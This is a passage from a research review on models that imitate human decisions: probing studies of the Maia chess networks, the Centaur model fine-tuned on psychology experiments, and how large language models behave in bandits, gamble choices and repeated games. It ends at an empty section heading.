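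The study also found that many of the supposedly human decisions at the highest ratings were not human. Engine accounts and accounts Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied 12% to 42% of the unfiltered data for ratings of 2800 to 2900, and 76% to 98% above 3000. Carlson removed these accounts. A model trained on the unfiltered records would have learned partly from near-optimal moves, and its strength would have seemed to come from imitating people.

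### What the network knows when it plays badly

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether Maia-2 fails to detect threats when it imitates a beginner, or represents them internally and still chooses the beginner's move.

In each of 1.15 million collected positions, Maia-2's top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at some higher setting. A blunder here is a move that reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. At the lowest setting, reducing the temperature would make Maia-2 blunder in all these positions, just as it would make a model always choose a gamble that everyone overvalues.

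Jiao and colleagues listed 172 concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a piece is under threat or a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the concept is present. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average at every rating setting, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained at the highest setting was still right about 93% of the time when tested at the lowest.

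They then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into move probabilities, and froze the other layers. They did this separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. The training labels were the best moves, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting. The table gives the share of new positions in which the network chose the best move.

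| Rating setting | Original output layer | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

The internal activity of a network imitating a beginner therefore contains most of the information needed to find the best move in these positions. But the 82.8% figure is weak evidence about how well Maia-2 could play whole games. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 solves at a high skill setting, so they already knew it could do the necessary computation. There is no reason to expect the same improvement in positions it never solves.

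The output layer also learned which moves were best from labels, and records of beginners' games don't contain that information. A further test partly addresses this concern. When the researchers trained the output layer only on the network's internal activity at the highest setting, it still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. Its training never paired the best move with activity at a low setting, so it can't have learned a special correction for beginners.

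A more serious limitation is that each output layer was retrained for a single concept, such as a fork or a threatened rook. In all its training and test positions, the best move dealt with that concept, so choosing the right layer already revealed what to look for, which a player in a real game doesn't know in advance. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original at every setting above the lowest band.

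The researchers also strengthened the internal features associated with a concept, without retraining Maia-2. This raised accuracy in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features. The effect is smaller but better evidence that the network's own output layer can use the information when the signal is stronger. This method also required knowing which concept mattered.

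The steady 96% is less surprising given Maia-2's design. The first part of the network processes the board without seeing the ratings, which affect only the two attention blocks that follow. Simple facts about the board could easily pass through those blocks unchanged.

Two years earlier, Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 and also found that the rating setting did not affect how accurately the network represented simple facts, such as whether a player can capture the queen. But the network represented Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position more accurately at higher settings. The two studies are compatible if the network always represents the threats on the board but estimates who is winning more accurately when imitating a stronger player. Jiao and colleagues deliberately left out of their list any concepts that require looking several moves ahead.

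### Where the extra skill comes from

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied how the rating setting changes the computation in Maia-3. The 23-million-parameter version has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads that move information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed. Averaging the heads' layer numbers, weighted by each head's effect, shows how deep in the network the most influential heads tend to be.

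For forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average depth increased at every step from a rating of 700 to 2500. The total increase was 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount across this range, while two heads in later layers became four to eight times as important for knight forks. At least one of those two seems to detect squares from which a knight could attack two pieces.

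So when the network imitates a stronger player, it relies more on specialised computations in its later layers, as well as choosing differently among the same finished results. This doesn't contradict Jiao and colleagues, who point out that retraining the output layer shows what that layer can recover, not where the original network adjusts its skill.

Litman found that the computation behind outright blunders also moved deeper as the rating rose, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though Maia-3 became less likely to play them, so greater depth isn't the same as better play. The main results come from one model size, though early tests on a smaller and a larger version gave consistent results.

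### Predicting people can take more knowledge than they have

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued in the 2023 essay *GPTs are predictors, not imitators* that predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it. For example, a person can easily pick a password and publish a scrambled version followed by the password itself. A model that predicts the password from the scrambled version has to reverse the scrambling, and the training loss rewards it for doing so even if the person who wrote the text couldn't.

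Recognising a trap helps a chess model predict when a beginner will fall into it and an expert won't. A model that predicts both groups can therefore benefit from knowledge that beginners lack. The results on Maia-2 fit this, since the network represents many of the threats that its moves don't address when it imitates beginners.

But they show only that Maia-2 has learned more than the weakest players it imitates know. Its training data also included games by players rated above 2000, who could see these threats. Yudkowsky's argument is about what would reduce the loss, which a network may not learn. Allie's shortfall at 2500 and Maia-3's difficulties with elite players show that these networks did not fully acquire human skill, even though doing so would have reduced their training loss.

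ChessFormer 1000 would be a better test of whether prediction can produce knowledge that no player in the training data had, because its training data included no games by strong players. Its rating of about 1500 isn't enough to show this, since removing different players' blunders could produce the same gain. Stronger evidence would be internal knowledge of tactics that players rated below 1000 almost never use.

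## Language models fine-tuned on psychology experiments

Some chess models are meant to win and others to play like people. Psychology researchers usually want only models that behave like people. If people take the better of two gambles 73% of the time, a good model of them also takes it 73% of the time, and a model that always took it would be a failure.

### How an experiment becomes text

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known model of this kind. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, with tasks such as bandits, gambles, memory tests and sorting objects into categories.

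Each participant's session becomes one document. It opens with the instructions, followed by a sentence or two per trial, for example that the participant pressed L and got 84 points. Special brackets mark each response, and the training loss covers only the text inside them, so the model isn't trained to predict the instructions or the points. When it predicts a person's hundredth choice, its input includes the first 99 choices and their results.

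Fine-tuning left Llama's original weights fixed and trained small additions to them, called adapters. If X is the input to a layer and W its fixed weights, the new output is

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ and L₂ are the trained matrices, and α scales their contribution. The dimension they share, called the rank, limits what the adapter can learn. Centaur's adapters have rank 8 and contain about 100 million parameters, equal to 0.15% of Llama's parameter count.

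### How well Centaur predicts people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They scored it by the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better. This is the same as cross-entropy loss, so a model scores better if it matches the noise in people's choices. Centaur scored 0.44, untuned Llama 0.58, and a collection of psychologists' models 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did (exp(−0.44)), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

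A score alone doesn't show how far a model is from perfect. A perfect model of people who take the better gamble 73% of the time would still score 0.58 on their choices.

The earlier preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, lists the scores by task. Here are some of them:

| Task | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles (choices13k) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
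| Less money now or more later | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Two-step task | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Horizon task | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Judging grammar | 1.44 | 1.99 | 1.41 |
| Go/no-go (press a key or hold back) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

According to the preprint's text, Centaur did worse than the psychologists' models in only one experiment, but the preprint's table shows that it did worse in two, the horizon task and grammar judgement.

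The perfect score in the last row is probably an artefact. In the sample transcript for this task, brackets appear only when the participant pressed the key, and there is only one key to press, so the opening bracket is enough to predict the answer.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison also disadvantages the psychologists' models. Researchers normally fit such models to each person separately. Here each model had one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could use each person's earlier choices to adapt its predictions to them.

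Information about each person's type can greatly improve a model's predictions. In the earlier example, half the people choose at random and half choose carefully, taking the better gamble 96% of the time. Without this information, a model's log loss is 0.58 at best (lower is better). With it, the average falls to 0.43, with 0.17 on the careful half and 0.69 on the random half.

Binz and colleagues tested how much Centaur relies on a participant's earlier choices by hiding them in two of the tasks in the table, choices13k and the choice between money now and later. Centaur then only matched the psychologists' models, so its advantage in those tasks seems to come mostly from adapting to the individual.

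### Centaur's own choices

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Namazova and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats the last choice. If people seldom switch, it predicts most choices well, because each prediction is based on the person's actual previous choice. If it had to generate a whole session from its own choices, it would almost never switch, even after the other option became better.

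Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play by itself, with its own choices added to its input. In the horizon task, a two-option bandit, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. The standard deviations were almost identical, at 2.89 and 2.90, but some of that spread comes from luck in the payoffs, which would affect any player. The averages were equivalent in a statistical test that allowed a difference of 3 points, which is more than one standard deviation.

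The two-step task gives better evidence about the spread of behaviour across players. Each first choice usually leads to a particular second stage, where the player may get a reward. Some people plan, using what they know about which first choice leads where. Others repeat a first choice that was followed by a reward. Both the human participants and Centaur's simulated players included pure planners, pure repeaters and players who mixed the two strategies. A model that had learned only average behaviour would have produced a mixed player every time.

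Namazova and colleagues got much less human-like behaviour when they sampled Centaur's choices at τ = 1. In one task, the first option paid off 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. On average, Centaur switched only weakly to the option that had become better. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Untuned Llama predicted human choices less well but switched more convincingly.

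However, the comparison data in this task came from a simulated learner with the same settings in all 32 runs, so it had none of the variety found in people. A few stuck runs would be realistic if a similar share of people get stuck.

Their result for the horizon task is harder to dismiss, because they compared Centaur with real participants and Psych-101 includes the task. People get either one free choice or six, and with six they explore more at first because they can still use what they learn. Centaur didn't show this effect or improve its choices over the six trials as people did. Binz and colleagues, however, had reported that Centaur explores about as much as people do. The two teams used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict, but neither paper resolves it.

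In a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101, players had to discover a hidden rule and notice when it changed. Centaur made many more errors than people did, so it neither copied human choices faithfully nor improved on them.

Researchers already use Centaur in place of participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from such models as often hard to tell from human behaviour and proposes testing new experiments on simulated people first. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) had AI agents develop theories from Centaur's choices, sampled at τ = 1, and reports that such theories can also predict real people's choices. This is encouraging, but a theory can get the main pattern right even if the simulated participants are too noisy or too alike.

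### Much smaller models

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. They averaged the loss over 38 tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with the 0.44 above. On this measure, their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524.

Model size had little effect on scores for new participants in familiar experiments. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters improved its score by 0.203, and using a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters instead improved the score by only another 0.019. With adapters of rank 32, the smaller model matched Centaur, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

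On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely scored between 0.788 and 1.033, worse than their scores of 0.509 to 0.537 on familiar experiments. Larger models did better on the new experiments. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat an untuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Most of the small models had therefore learned how people behave in particular experiments, which didn't carry over well to others.

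Centaur generalises to some extent. Binz and colleagues tested it on a three-option bandit, a task absent from Psych-101, and it scored 0.42 against Llama's 0.62 (lower is better). *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large as Psych-101. On the tasks new to Psych-201, Centaur predicted people better than untuned Llama by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

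### How much of the variation is noise?

Oh and Gobet also varied the amount of training data. Each doubling helped the 14-billion-parameter model less than the one before, with gains of 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. If models of very different sizes stop at nearly the same score and more data barely helps, most of the remaining loss may come from noise that no model could predict. Oh and Gobet suggest using small models to estimate this noise ceiling. They acknowledge that the training method could instead explain the plateau, since all their models used adapters and learned only to predict the next choice.

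A noise ceiling also depends on what information the model gets. Centaur exceeded the ceiling in the two tasks where Binz and colleagues could estimate one by standard methods. This is possible because those methods treat each choice as independent of the person's earlier ones, so some of what they count as noise can be predicted from the person's history.

When a psychological theory predicts someone's choices badly, the theory may be wrong for that person, or the person may just be noisy. In the cross-entropy loss described earlier, a wrong theory adds to the divergence and noise adds to the entropy. To distinguish the two, Ger, Shahar and Shahar, in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, compare the theory with a recurrent network, a flexible model that reads a sequence step by step and has no theory built in. If the network predicts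 the person much better than the theory does, the theory is probably wrong. If both predict equally badly, the person is probably noisy.

The first test used simulated players of the two-step task, in three groups of 100, each with its own decision rule and with different amounts of noise. The network predicted the players' choices almost as well as the rules that had generated them. A hypothetical laboratory that knew only one of the rules could use the network to judge whether that rule was wrong for a given player, and would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 70% using a simpler statistical model.

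The second measure is how long the network can train before it starts to fit chance patterns in the data. With the same network and amount of data, this happens sooner when the choices are noisier.

Ger and colleagues then studied 54 people who did the task in three sessions. A standard theory predicted choices less well for participants with low IQ scores than for those with high scores. Both measures suggested that the low scorers chose more noisily rather than by a different rule.

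The *eLife* assessment published with the paper calls the technique valuable and the evidence from simulations solid, but adds that more work is needed to understand how well it applies to real experiments. Each simulated player used one rule throughout, whereas a person may change strategy halfway through or get tired. A network with too little data to detect such changes would count them as noise, so the method can overestimate how random people are.

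General facts about a person explain little of the variation in choices. Binz and colleagues gave language models participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. This changed predictions of individual choices by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Earlier choices are more informative, at least within a task. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) extends the use of past behaviour by training a model on the same people's behaviour in different tasks.

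### Prediction and explanation

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour without a theory of the mind. A theory has to rule things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn this pattern if the training data contained it. Orr and colleagues also object that Binz and colleagues didn't compare Centaur with models based on cognitive architectures, which are detailed proposals for how memory, learning and decisions work together.

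Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. They say Centaur would teach psychologists little even if it behaved plausibly, because predicting behaviour doesn't explain it.

Binz and colleagues' best answer is an example in which Centaur's predictions helped them find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model read the transcripts and proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises bad predictions and extra parameters (lower is better), while Centaur scored 72.5. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule didn't, and found that people had followed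 a better expert against the majority. A rule that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and is easy to understand.

This shows that good predictions can reveal a pattern in choices that seem random. It doesn't make Centaur a theory, and Oh and Gobet agree that their own models aren't theories either.

### What the training data already contain

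A model might also predict people well by using shortcuts in the transcripts. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a test by Wei Liu and Nai Ding, who changed the instructions in four tasks to "Please choose option A". Centaur kept giving answers that fitted the original task, whereas a person would presumably have chosen A. The test shows that Centaur can ignore instructions, but it doesn't address Centaur's success with new participants and new experiments.

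Oh and Gobet removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments to find out what their models relied on. They measured how much of the improvement over random guessing was left. Suppose a model scores 0.44 on a task with two options, where guessing scores 0.69. With their average results, the scores would be:

| What the model reads | Improvement left | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0.44 |
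| No instructions | 84% | 0.48 |
| Vague words in place of what the person saw and earned | −12% | 0.72 |
| Only the person's earlier choices | −26% | 0.76 |

The small effect of removing the instructions agrees with Liu and Ding. But the models clearly used what participants saw and earned, so they weren't just continuing a pattern of key presses. Oh and Gobet didn't retrain the models on the shortened text, and unfamiliar input alone can make a model do worse than guessing, so the negative figures don't mean that earlier choices contain no information.

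Llama's original training data may also have included descriptions of these experiments. Binz and colleagues found no sign that Llama had memorised the transcripts, but they only checked the text before the first human choice. Their test therefore couldn't detect whether Llama had learned how people usually behave from articles about the experiments. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that other language models without this fine-tuning could fit people's choices in the two-step task about as well as Centaur, once they were given information about the task's structure. Training on millions of human choices may therefore be unnecessary for some tasks.

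In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Haijiang Yan and Thomas Griffiths trained a much smaller transformer only on the kind of arithmetic needed to calculate a gamble's average payoff. The training data contained no ordinary text or human choices, which avoids the problem of prior reading. The researchers then used the model's internal representations of gambles to predict what people chose, and did better than many traditional psychological models. The representations worked best when numbers appeared in the training sums about as often as they do in everyday life.

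This suggests that some human quirks could come from learning to calculate with familiar numbers. But the researchers still needed human choices to fit a final, simple regression from the network's representations to people's decisions. The network provided a useful representation of each gamble, and the regression learned how people respond to it, including how noisily. The result is therefore weaker evidence than human-like choices from a network trained without any human data would be.

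### Could such a model also state the best choice?

The arithmetic model learned from correct answers, and its representations helped predict the decisions of people, who often choose differently. So a network can contain information about the right answer and still predict human errors well, as Maia-2 did when it imitated beginners at chess.

Centaur may be similar. Binz and colleagues report that it did about as well as Llama on general tests of knowledge and reasoning and scored higher on a separate set of psychology tasks, so fine-tuning on human choices hadn't made it generally less capable. However, Oh and Gobet found that their models lost some ability in areas far from the training data.

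Training for correct answers can make a model worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared language models before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants or improves their reasoning. The reasoning models predicted human choices 0.14 standard deviations worse than the originals. Their most probable answers also matched people's choices less often. Reducing randomness alone, as a lower temperature does, would not have changed those answers, so the training also changed which answers the models favoured.

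None of this shows whether Centaur can identify the better of two gambles when it predicts that 73% of people will choose one of them. Its training loss depends only on what people chose, so its most probable choice may be a mistake that most people make. A direct test would present Centaur with the same gambles twice, once as a transcript to continue and once with a question about which gamble pays more on average.

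## How general-purpose language models choose in bandits, gambles and repeated games

The developers of the best-known language models have not disclosed the training text, and they train the models further on people's ratings of answers and on problems with checkable solutions. A finished model's choices are therefore only indirect evidence about what it learned by imitating people. A model that chooses better than people might have averaged out their noise, learned from textbooks how to calculate an expected value, or acquired the skill in later training.

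*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites a known result for the usual kind of later training, which rewards approved answers but penalises departures from the original model. The ideal outcome multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. This is the same formula as in reward-weighted imitation, except that the reward r measures approval instead of points and β replaces η. Suppose the original model chooses the better of our two gambles 73% of the time. If β = 1 and the reward for that choice is 1 higher than for the other, the figure rises to 88%. If the raters prefer the worse gamble by the same amount, perhaps because it sounds safer, the figure falls from 73% to 50%.

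### GPT-4 and regret in 2024

Park and colleagues tested GPT-4 on repeated choices between two actions with losses from 0 to 10. Before each round, they gave GPT-4 both actions' past losses and asked for the probability of taking each action next. The prompt did not mention regret or explain how to use the history. GPT-4 stated the probabilities, so the randomness in its policy came from the content of its answers and not just from the sampling temperature.

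In some games the losses were random, and in others they followed a straight line or a wave. No finite experiment can prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so Park and colleagues devised two statistical tests. One counts how often the average regret per round falls from one round to the next. A game of 25 rounds has 24 such changes, and if each were a coin flip, the average would fall 18 or more times in about 1% of games. The other test fits a line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the round number. A slope below 1 suggests sublinear growth, and regret that grows as the square root of the number of rounds would have a slope of 0.5.

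A player with linear regret can pass both tests. Suppose a player loses 10 points while learning, and then loses half a point more per round than the best fixed action would. Regret after t rounds is 10 + 0.5t. Average regret per round is 0.5 + 10/t, which falls every round, and the fitted slope over 500 rounds is about 0.7.

GPT-4 passed in most of the games, sometimes with lower regret than follow-the-regularised-leader and follow-the-perturbed-leader. GPT-3.5 and the open models Mixtral and Llama 3 did worse. For games of 500 rounds, the researchers switched to GPT-4o, a cheaper successor, and gave it only the total past loss of each action. On random losses, its regret slopes were 0.85 and 0.86, which are too high to rule out linear regret. The two algorithms had slopes of 0.52 to 0.68.

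The researchers also had language models play repeated games against each other. Each model saw what its actions would have earned in earlier rounds but not the payoff table. The models played six types of two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma, with 20 repeats of each, and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Their regret was again sublinear by these tests in most games, and often lower than the algorithms' regret. Occasionally it was negative, which is possible because a player who switches actions at the right times can earn more than one who repeats any single action.

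GPT-4 also did well on the alternating losses on which follow-the-leader does badly, because it predicted the alternation. It failed in the two cases already described, a noisier alternation and an opponent who always penalised the more likely action. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did no better in 20 runs of each. On the noisier alternation, both models' regret grew linearly. Splitting probability evenly between the two actions would have kept regret low there, so they must have given the worse action more than half the probability on average.

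Park and colleagues fitted a generalised quantal response rule to GPT-4's choices. The rule matched GPT-4 in ordinary games but not in these two cases. Park and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can act like a quantal responder but doesn't always. Even the successful fit is fairly weak evidence for their theorem about optimal-action labels. They compared regret, which can be the same under very different rules, and the fitted rule had a separate noise scale for every round. The rule also uses only the total loss of each action, so it can't represent a player who predicts an alternation from the order of the losses. GPT-4 did make such predictions, so its low regret didn't always come from the process in the theorem.

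### Predicting which gamble people take

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 9,831 choices between gambles from choices13k, each of which at least 15 people had faced. They asked models to predict a participant's choice, to estimate the share of people who would take each gamble, or to choose as a participant would. They told the models either to answer immediately or to reason first.

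When a model answered immediately, the researchers usually sampled one answer per human participant, at a temperature of 0.7. They took a single answer at temperature zero if the model reasoned first, because the answers at 0.7 never varied in a trial on 1,000 problems. The table shows the results for predicting a participant's choice.

| Model and prompt | Correlation with people's choices | Squared error against people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
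|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, immediate | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B, immediate | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, immediate | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value, but when the larger models used reasoning, they predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o did much the same when it chose as a participant. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had done.

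Reasoning improved the correlation with people's choices in all four models but increased the squared error in three of them. A model that always gives the same answer predicts 100% where the true share is 73%, so it can identify the more popular gamble without capturing the noise in people's choices. GPT-4o is the exception, probably because the researchers sampled only one immediate answer per problem from it, which made those predictions all-or-nothing too.

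Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer a person's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. Psychologists have found that people, too, interpret others' choices as more rational than they are. Text written by people may therefore describe decisions as more rational than they were, and Liu and colleagues add that editors remove mistakes from much published writing. A model trained on such text would imitate people's accounts of decisions, which contain less noise than the decisions themselves.

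Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 newer models with 360 people in the United States. They used only three basic pairs of gambles but varied the order, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past outcomes. They asked each model 10 times per condition at a temperature of 1.

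The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with the rule of maximising the average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.14 for people. The human correlation was lower than the 0.48 above, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people depart from this rule.

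Most of the conversational models' departures from the rule were unlike people's. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's choices. Changing the order of the gambles, or presenting losses instead of gains, affected the conversational models far more than it affected people.

All the leading models chose more consistently than the human sample. But the researchers compared repeated answers from one model with the pooled answers of 360 people. Pooled answers look noisy when people have different tastes, even if each person chooses consistently.

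The open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version of it trained for mathematical reasoning was much closer to maximising the average payoff. A larger Qwen model showed the same difference between versions. This suggests that the near-optimal choices of these models came mainly from later training, not from imitating text.

### Learning by trial and error

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. In one task, the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Two decks have larger rewards but penalties that make them worse in the long run. The researchers changed the wording and payoffs because the models' training text probably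 described the original task.

All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and all but GPT-4o came close to standard bandit algorithms. According to a learning model fitted to the choices, they also picked the deck with the highest learned value more consistently than people did. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, which have the same average payoff. Each language model favoured one of them, but not always the same one.

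In another task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on its colour. The models almost always picked the more common colour, while people often didn't when the split was 6 to 4. People bet more as the odds improved, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. This gave them the highest scores, though a cautious person might reasonably bet less. Gemini bet little and scored lower than people.

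In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) used a simpler bandit in which a player visits planet X or planet Y to look for gold. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each played 200 games of 100 trials in every condition, at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2. Only one-letter answers counted, so the models couldn't reason in writing before answering.

When both planets had gold 25% of the time, the models' visits were split fairly evenly on average, like those of people in an earlier experiment, but the models' individual games were more lopsided. The share of visits to a planet had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points among people and 36 to 45 in the results reported for the models. At temperature zero, the models visited one planet at least 80 times in 90% to 97% of games. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3%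 of the time.

This rigidity didn't reduce how much gold the models found, because the planets were equally good. When X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models at temperature zero visited X in 95% to 98% of trials. Gemini found gold 74 times, about as often as a player who always chose X. However, X was always the better planet and the one the models nearly always tried first, so we can't tell from this experiment how often they would get stuck on a worse option after a lucky start.

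Wang and colleagues attribute the rigidity to slow learning combined with almost noiseless choice. Their estimates of λ were close to 5, the highest value the fit allowed, so the true values could be higher. Li and colleagues instead found that models learned faster than people. The two teams used different tasks and different learning formulas, so their learning rates aren't directly comparable.

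The rigid play in these games could reflect self-delusion, in which a model treats its own earlier choices as those of an informed player, or just a tendency to repeat a letter that appears often in the prompt.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separate gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then identifies the 90% button. Up to three buttons can be unavailable in any round. The 46 people played 4,600 games in total, and each model played at least 1,400 in each condition.

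An ideal player would succeed in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The researchers tested eight models with and without extended reasoning. On average, reasoning reduced the success lost to poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points, but the success lost to poor button choices by only 3.0. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, a difference that a single score doesn't show.

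Further training can also lower regret without producing better exploration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-option bandits. Some models learned to reproduce worked calculations from the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward + 0.5 √(ln t / n)

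after t rounds, where n is the number of times the player has tried that option. The second term favours options with little evidence. Other models learned by reinforcement learning in games of 50 rounds, with rewards based on points, on regret, or on whether each choice matched UCB's.

The trained models had about as little regret as UCB, even in games six times as long as those in training. But they were more likely than the original models to abandon the best option early and never return to it. Models rewarded for matching UCB often earned more than UCB because they explored less. UCB is nearly optimal and has no choice noise, but these models still learned a greedier variant instead of copying it. As with the small transformers trained on simulated bandits, greediness can raise the average score while making a few games go very badly.

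### What a fitted lambda measures

If a language model's choices follow the logit rule, the fitted λ should depend on the sampling temperature in a predictable way. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*. The model was given the colour of a ball and had to say which of two boxes it came from. The researchers ran 400 scenarios, which varied in the proportions of red and blue balls and in the prior odds, 20 times each at every temperature.

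| Temperature | Fitted λ | Chance of picking a box that is 55% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to infinite | 100% |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 93% |
| 1 | 8.93 | 86% |

The last column follows from the paper's formula, 1 / (1 + exp(2λ(1 − 2p))), where p is the probability of the box given the ball. As expected, λ rises as the temperature falls, but not by the expected amounts. If the model's internal scores were proportional to expected payoffs, as Huang and colleagues assume, halving the temperature would double λ from 8.93 to 17.86, but it rose by only about half.

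Huang and colleagues also found that the noise added by sampling can be useful. A single answer was most accurate at temperature zero, but a majority vote among three or five answers did better at higher temperatures.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun give a stronger warning in a corrected analysis of 1,855 games played by seven language models at temperature 1. In their bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have a number at least that high. The language models bluffed at rates from 11% to 73%. Assuming that each would keep bluffing at its past rate predicted new choices at least as well as every quantal response and equilibrium model they tried. The λ fitted in a quantal response model may therefore summarise how often a language model bluffs without showing that it responds to payoffs.

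The fitted λ can be misleading, as in their repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated in about 90% of rounds with valid answers, which is very consistent, yet the fitted λ was practically zero, the value for someone who flips a coin. On balance, the models chose the action that the fit's payoff formula ranked lower, and no positive λ can describe a player who does that reliably.

Kimi K2 used up its word limit and returned an empty answer on 1,274 of its 1,280 moves in the bluffing game. The software replaced each empty answer with a fixed move, and the first version of the paper, since corrected, treated those moves as Kimi K2's strategy.

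### Why the studies disagree

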